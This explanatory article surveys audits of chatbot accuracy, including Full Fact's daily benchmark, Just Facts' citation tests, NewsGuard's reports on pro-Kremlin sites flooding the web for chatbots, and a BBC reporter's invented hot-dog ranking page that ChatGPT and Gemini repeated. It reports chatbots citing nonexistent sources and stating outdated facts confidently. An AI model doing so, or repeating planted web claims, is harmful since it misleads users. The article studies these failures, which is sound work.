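Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its new benchmark, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions included whether voters need identification and how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year. The chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi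 tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings.

Many of the wrong answers had once been right. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini made a different kind of mistake when calculating small-boat arrivals. It correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August to get 12,210, but this result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

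Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, considers the tone a bigger problem than the mistakes, because right and outdated answers sounded equally confident. This matches the laboratory finding that a model's wording is a poor guide to its reliability. A date would have helped more than a hedge, because "£8.86, according to a page from 2024" would have shown the reader that the figure might be out of date.

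Assistants can repeat false claims even after fact-checkers have published corrections. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after it had written about them. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that Google's summaries failed to recognise at least ten misleading clips, all from videos that Full Fact had already checked. An assistant still has to find the correction, match it to the question and give it enough weight.

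An audit's failure rate also depends on how many kinds of fault it counts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

### Citations that don't support the answer

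A chatbot can also give a correct answer but cite a source that doesn't support it or doesn't exist. The research organisation Just Facts put 100 questions to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, each designed to elicit a false claim popular on the political left or right. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują* reports that the chatbots answered between 73% and 94% of the questions correctly, depending on the chatbot and the claim's political side.

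The assistants' citations were much worse. Of the 419 sources they gave, 104 were web pages that did not exist and 77 did not support the claim in question. Just Facts judged only 46% valid, with ChatGPT highest at 57% and Grok lowest at 32%. A reader who checked one of the missing pages might reject a correct answer.

NPR cites a less severe result from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources, though few of these claims were made up. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages. Just Facts counted bad sources rather than unsupported claims, so the two rates measure different things.

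### Propaganda, borrowed names and missing sources

NewsGuard suspects that propagandists are filling the web with text for chatbots to find. It reports that a group of pro-Kremlin sites called the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, an average of about 17,400 articles per claim. Laboratory tests changed a model's answer with far fewer copies.

But chatbots can also repeat a false claim because they find no reliable source on the subject. According to NPR, Wack found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. These conditions often occur together, both for obscure questions in general and for invented stories, which have no reliable coverage until somebody debunks them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test false claims with equal amounts of propaganda but different amounts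 of reliable coverage.

Chatbots can also repeat propaganda without citing it directly. In *Stochastic lies*, outlets tied directly to the Kremlin made up less than 1% of Perplexity's references, yet 36% of its answers did not fully match the experts' baseline. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may take a false claim from a Reuters article that debunks it, leave out the debunking and credit the claim to Reuters. They did not test this, but such an answer would lend Reuters' credibility to a claim Reuters had rejected. In NPR's test, however, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its debunks. Those sources may have misled Claude, or the stories it got wrong may have had fewer other sources.

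Copilot and ChatGPT both attributed one of these claims to a source, but only ChatGPT gave the reader a reason to doubt it. China-friendly sources had exaggerated how many Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president. When NewsGuard asked about the petition, Copilot repeated the claim and cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, not from audited data.

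The audits contain a few cases that look like deference to authority. Meta AI credited the story about Ukrainian soldiers to *Le Point*, and NewsGuard found that chatbots confused century-old newspapers with Russian sites with similar names. In both cases a false claim appeared under a respected name, as in the Ardmouth notice. But nobody asked the chatbots about the same stories without those names, so the names may have made no difference.

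Real outlets also make mistakes. In June 2025 the *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au published a false claim about Chinese transport planes flying to Iran, which the airline Cargolux denied. NewsGuard had given the two outlets trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100, and it reports that chatbots treated the claim as fact. A chatbot that knew all of NewsGuard's ratings would probably have made the same mistake, with some justification, and could have caught it only by checking with Cargolux.

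### One invented page about hot dogs

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily he could get a false claim into an assistant's answer. He wrote a page for his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that the page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which doesn't exist.

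Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's tools were repeating the claim. Gemini reproduced the page almost word for word in its app and in the summaries above Google's search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that such tools only sometimes link to their source. A reader who opened his page would have seen that Germain himself had written the ranking that named him champion.

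Germain's page looked unofficial. It was on a personal site with little traffic, and its author had an obvious interest in the result. The experiment therefore shows that the tools failed to check a weak source, not that chatbots trust anything that looks official, as is sometimes claimed. A test of authority bias would need a second invented contest, described on a page with the crest of an invented federation, to see whether assistants repeated that one more readily.

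The topic also made the test easy, since nobody else had written about journalists eating hot dogs. When Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* later published a page naming herself champion, the assistant still named Germain. Germain thinks his page had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false.

Companies use the same method for profit. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found that a brand of cannabis gummies had got an assistant to describe its products as free from side effects.

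### What the companies changed

Google's summary soon stopped naming Germain. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the answer opened with "Based on available information" and said that no prominent tech journalist was known for competing. The statement was accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from the opening phrase that there had been a hoax. After further questions, Google mentioned a case of misinformation about a journalist, without naming him or linking to his page or the BBC's report. ChatGPT at first offered a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it traced the claim to a single misleading source, named Germain and linked to his page, so a reader could check the explanation.

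Correcting one answer doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Germain had also written a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, some of whom were made up. When his *Scientific American* interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's summary presented two of them as standouts.

Google also later changed its spam policies, whose definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search". eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the change to the BBC experiment, although Google describes it as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, according to Gizmodo.

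None of the ten companies in NewsGuard's 2025 audit responded to its request for comment. In 2026, several companies replied to NPR. Google disagreed with the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links and that the questions were rare in practice. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it encourages users to review sources. The failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, and Google had updated some of its answers.

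These corrections help anyone who asks the same questions, but they make those questions useless for a later audit. An assistant could pass a repeat of NPR's test because its developer had fixed 30 answers, yet still accept the next invented page. NewsGuard therefore offers new claims to researchers who want to check its results. The change to Google's spam policy is broader, but PPC Land notes that Google has often been slow to build systems to enforce such rules at scale. The Ardmouth notice would break the new rule if somebody had written it to mislead assistants, but the page can still appear in a search until Google detects the forgery.
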